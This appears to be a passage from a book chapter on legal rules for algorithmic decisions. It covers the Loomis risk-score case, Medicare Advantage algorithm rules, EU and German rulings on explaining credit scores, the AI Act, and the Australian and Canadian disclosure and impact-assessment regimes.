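In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the developer kept its weights secret, and that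 a score built from group data denied him an individualized sentence.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. Judges may consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and what conditions to impose. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison an offender or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether someone can be supervised safely. A judge who considers the score must state other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain scores must also carry warnings, including that the developer does not disclose how the tool weighs its factors and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

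These limits are hard to apply. If a judge concludes that an offender can't live safely in the community, she has usually decided to imprison him. The demand for independent reasons is also easy to meet, because the same facts can support a range of sentences. Suppose a man's record and offence would justify anything from three to six years, and the judge raises his sentence from four years to six because of a high score. She can truthfully cite the record and the offence as reasons for the sentence, even though the score added two years.

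Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. An appeal court can't test this from a single case. Researchers can detect the effect of scores across thousands of cases, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia, but that does not help a particular defendant show that a score lengthened his sentence. The written warnings probably offer limited protection too, given the evidence that instructions do not prevent automation bias.

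### Medicare and the individual patient

In April 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, adopted a rule on the evidence that private insurers must base Medicare Advantage coverage decisions on. Since January 2024, an insurer deciding whether care is medically necessary has had to consider the patient's own medical history, her doctors' recommendations and the clinical notes, along with Medicare's coverage criteria.

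In February 2024 the agency explained how the rule applies to algorithms. An insurer may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but it breaks the rule if it bases the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances. It cannot end payment for a nursing facility solely because of a predicted length of stay; someone must first reassess the patient's condition.

Suppose software predicts a 20-day stay for a woman recovering from a broken hip. The insurer could use the prediction to schedule an assessment on day 18. If the assessment shows that she can walk and climb stairs, that is the reason to send her home, and the prediction adds little to it. The average patient's recovery by day 20 doesn't justify sending her home if she still can't get out of bed without help.

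The rule is stricter than *Loomis* because it requires the patient's own facts to support the refusal, but it has a similar weakness. An insurer could put an assessment in every file while pressing staff to keep to the predicted date, which is close to what the nH Predict plaintiffs allege. In late 2024 the agency proposed further provisions on artificial intelligence in Medicare Advantage, but its April 2025 final rule left them out, and the 2023 requirement stayed in place.

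### Explaining a credit score

European law gives people a separate right to learn how an automated decision used their data. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to that person's data.

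According to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), the ruling says that a complex formula alone does not meet the duty to explain a result, but an account of how different data would have changed the result can. A company cannot refuse to explain merely by mentioning trade secrets. A regulator or court has to weigh the secret against the person's interest in knowing.

A German court applied such a rule to SCHUFA, the credit agency. In July 2018 a bank had refused a €5,000 loan to an applicant with no record of missed payments. SCHUFA had given her a score of 85.96 per cent, which the bank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk", according to PPC Land. SCHUFA told her which types of data it generally uses in its scores but kept the calculation secret. In June 2020 the data protection regulator in Hesse accepted that disclosure as sufficient.

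The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden disagreed in November 2025 (IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, dates the judgment to December). It held that SCHUFA must say which of the applicant's data it used, rank them by their influence on her score and explain why they help to predict payment. SCHUFA must also explain how changes in the data would alter the score, but it may keep the formula and the comparison groups secret. The court ordered the regulator to act against SCHUFA but let the regulator decide how, and it allowed an appeal.

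Germany's highest civil court has since settled who can claim such an explanation. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside four Dresden judgments that had ordered SCHUFA to explain its scores. The right to an explanation currently applies only if a score led to a harmful decision, which the Dresden court had not established, as Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports. The cases now return to Dresden, where SCHUFA's original replies will not be enough if the claimants can show such harm.

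The same judgment made the harm easier to prove. A rejected applicant can't see how the bank made its decision, so she need only show that SCHUFA sent the bank a score and that the refusal came at about the same time. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), the court will then presume that the score was decisive, though SCHUFA can try to rebut this. A change to German law, due to take effect on 20 November 2026, is expected to give people an explanation whether or not a score has cost them a contract.

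### From an explanation to a justification

Even if SCHUFA explained the loan applicant's score perfectly, she would still not know why the bank refuses people with that score. She would learn which entries lowered her score to 85.96 per cent, and that one fewer recent credit application would have raised it to 89. She could then check the entries and plan her next application.

If the score means an 85.96 per cent chance of repayment, the chance of default is about 14 per cent. The earlier cut-off formula applies, with *C* as the profit the bank loses by refusing a good borrower and *L* as the loss when a borrower defaults. Suppose *L* is €3,000. If *C* is €400, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default exceeds 400/3,400, or about 12 per cent, so it should turn her down. If *C* is €600, the limit rises to 600/3,600, or about 17 per cent, so it should lend to her. The explanation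 of her score would be the same in both cases.

SCHUFA may not know these figures. It knows how it calculated the score, while the bank knows why it acts on the score, so a full justification would need information from both. The justification would also have to address whether the bank may treat people this way, and calculating the bank's profits does not settle that question.

### Article 86 and Australia's disclosure duty

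Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the role of a high-risk AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank that used such a system's score would then have to describe its own decision as well as the score. But the article requires only an explanation, so the bank could comply by accurately describing a bad policy.

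Article 86 also has gaps. De Bellis concludes that it would not cover the program that accused the taxpayer of fraud, because the Act's high-risk category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. In *Case 1*, the EU contributor doubts that the restaurant owner's bonus falls into a high-risk category either. The EU has also postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to December 2027, so it is unclear how far anyone can rely on the article before then.

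Australia has chosen a lighter duty, which starts on 10 December 2026. If an organisation covered by the Privacy Act uses a computer program and personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people, its privacy policy must say so and list the kinds of information and decisions involved. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to such a decision, so an organisation cannot avoid it by having an employee sign at the end.

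Journalists and regulators can use a published policy to learn that a practice exists. A rejected tenant may not think to read the policy, and if she does, she learns nothing about her own application from a statement that the letting agency "uses software to assess applications".

### Justification before anyone uses the system

Unlike the rules above, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to explain why they want a system before they use it. They must first complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that covers their reasons for automating and the risks. The answers determine an impact level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter duties, including outside review and fuller explanations. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

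A project with 26 to 50 per cent of the available risk points is at level II, and one with 51 to 75 per cent is at level III. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for protective measures, the questionnaire reduces the project's risk score by 15 per cent. A project at 55 per cent then falls to about 47 per cent and drops to level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The protective measures may well deserve the credit, but the department fills in the form itself and has an interest in the result. The directive is also an internal government policy, which leaves enforcement largely to the government.

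In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose that high-risk systems should be unlawful by default. A developer would have to show beforehand that its system is accurate and fair, does not discriminate or manipulate, and has a legitimate purpose and legal basis. At present, a person who suspects an unfair score usually has to prove it with evidence that the developer holds. Under this proposal, missing evidence would count against the developer.

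Wang and colleagues take a similar view of predictive optimisation. They would have developers answer their seven objections before critics have to demonstrate harm. This would test a system's purpose as well as its accuracy. For example, a developer would have to explain why predicting who will drop out is a sensible way to decide who gets a bursary.

Requiring proof only from new systems can keep a worse existing method in use. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year, its staff get 25 per cent of them wrong, and a proposed model would get 18 per cent wrong. Each year of delay then results in 700 extra mistakes, even though the staff never had to prove that their method was sound. Developers should be able to meet the burden of proof by comparing their system with existing practice, for instance in a randomised trial like the one that tested risk scores in child protection. That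 trial gave better evidence than a licence application could, and it required putting the tool into use.

### Whether validation is reason enough

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), the American administrative law scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that an agency can meet its duty to give reasons without giving reasons specific to each case. They think it can instead state the objective its algorithm serves, show that the law permits that objective, and prove by testing that the algorithm achieves it. The person affected could also see the data held about her and correct mistakes. American courts do not expect perfect transparency, and they generally defer to agencies on technical matters. They also consider the risk of error when deciding how much procedure someone is owed, and a well-tested algorithm may reduce that risk.

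This view has considerable merit. A speed camera's calibration certificate is a better reason to trust its reading than anything a police officer could add about the particular car. Reasons written for each case can also be empty, as the sentence in the *Loomis* example would be. Harris County's magistrates wrote reasons for their bail decisions and still often disagreed about similar defendants.

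The standard is also demanding. The officials who cut humanities grants with ChatGPT would have failed it on two grounds, because their objective was unlawful and nobody had tested the answers. COMPAS would have had difficulty meeting it in Wisconsin in 2016, when nobody had validated the tool on the state's own population. The requirement to state the objective would have exposed the kind of fault alleged in the Estonian school case, where accurate software might have served the wrong aim.

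Most of the rules above require more than testing an algorithm in advance. Medicare's rule forbids insurers from relying on a prediction, even a well-tested one, in place of the patient's own condition. *Loomis* requires other factors that support the sentence. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling entitles people to learn how a company used their data, and *Vavilov* requires officials to respond to the main points a person raises, which cannot be done by testing beforehand. Canada's directive requires both testing in advance and explanations afterwards. Coglianese and Lehr wrote about American law and may be right about its constitutional minimum, but their argument does not extend to these rules.

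In practice, specific reasons help people find mistakes. Suppose a benefits agency refuses 10,000 claims using a system that is right about 95 per cent of them. The agency can truthfully tell every claimant that a lawful, validated system refused her claim, but the 500 people wrongly refused could not tell from this that their refusals were mistakes. If the agency instead writes "our records show that you own a second home", a claimant who sold that home last year knows what to dispute.

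*Case 1* describes an American case in which a company misreported a woman's student loans during the pandemic, and her credit score fell by 97 points. She said that the scoring firm's algorithm kept the error after somebody pointed it out, and that she lost a home she had applied for. The court dismissed her claim on other grounds.

Coglianese and Lehr's proposal to show people their data would help with such an error, provided somebody then corrected it. Seeing her data would help Maya prove that the card reader was broken, but it would not help her if every entry were accurate and the college had never asked why she missed her classes.
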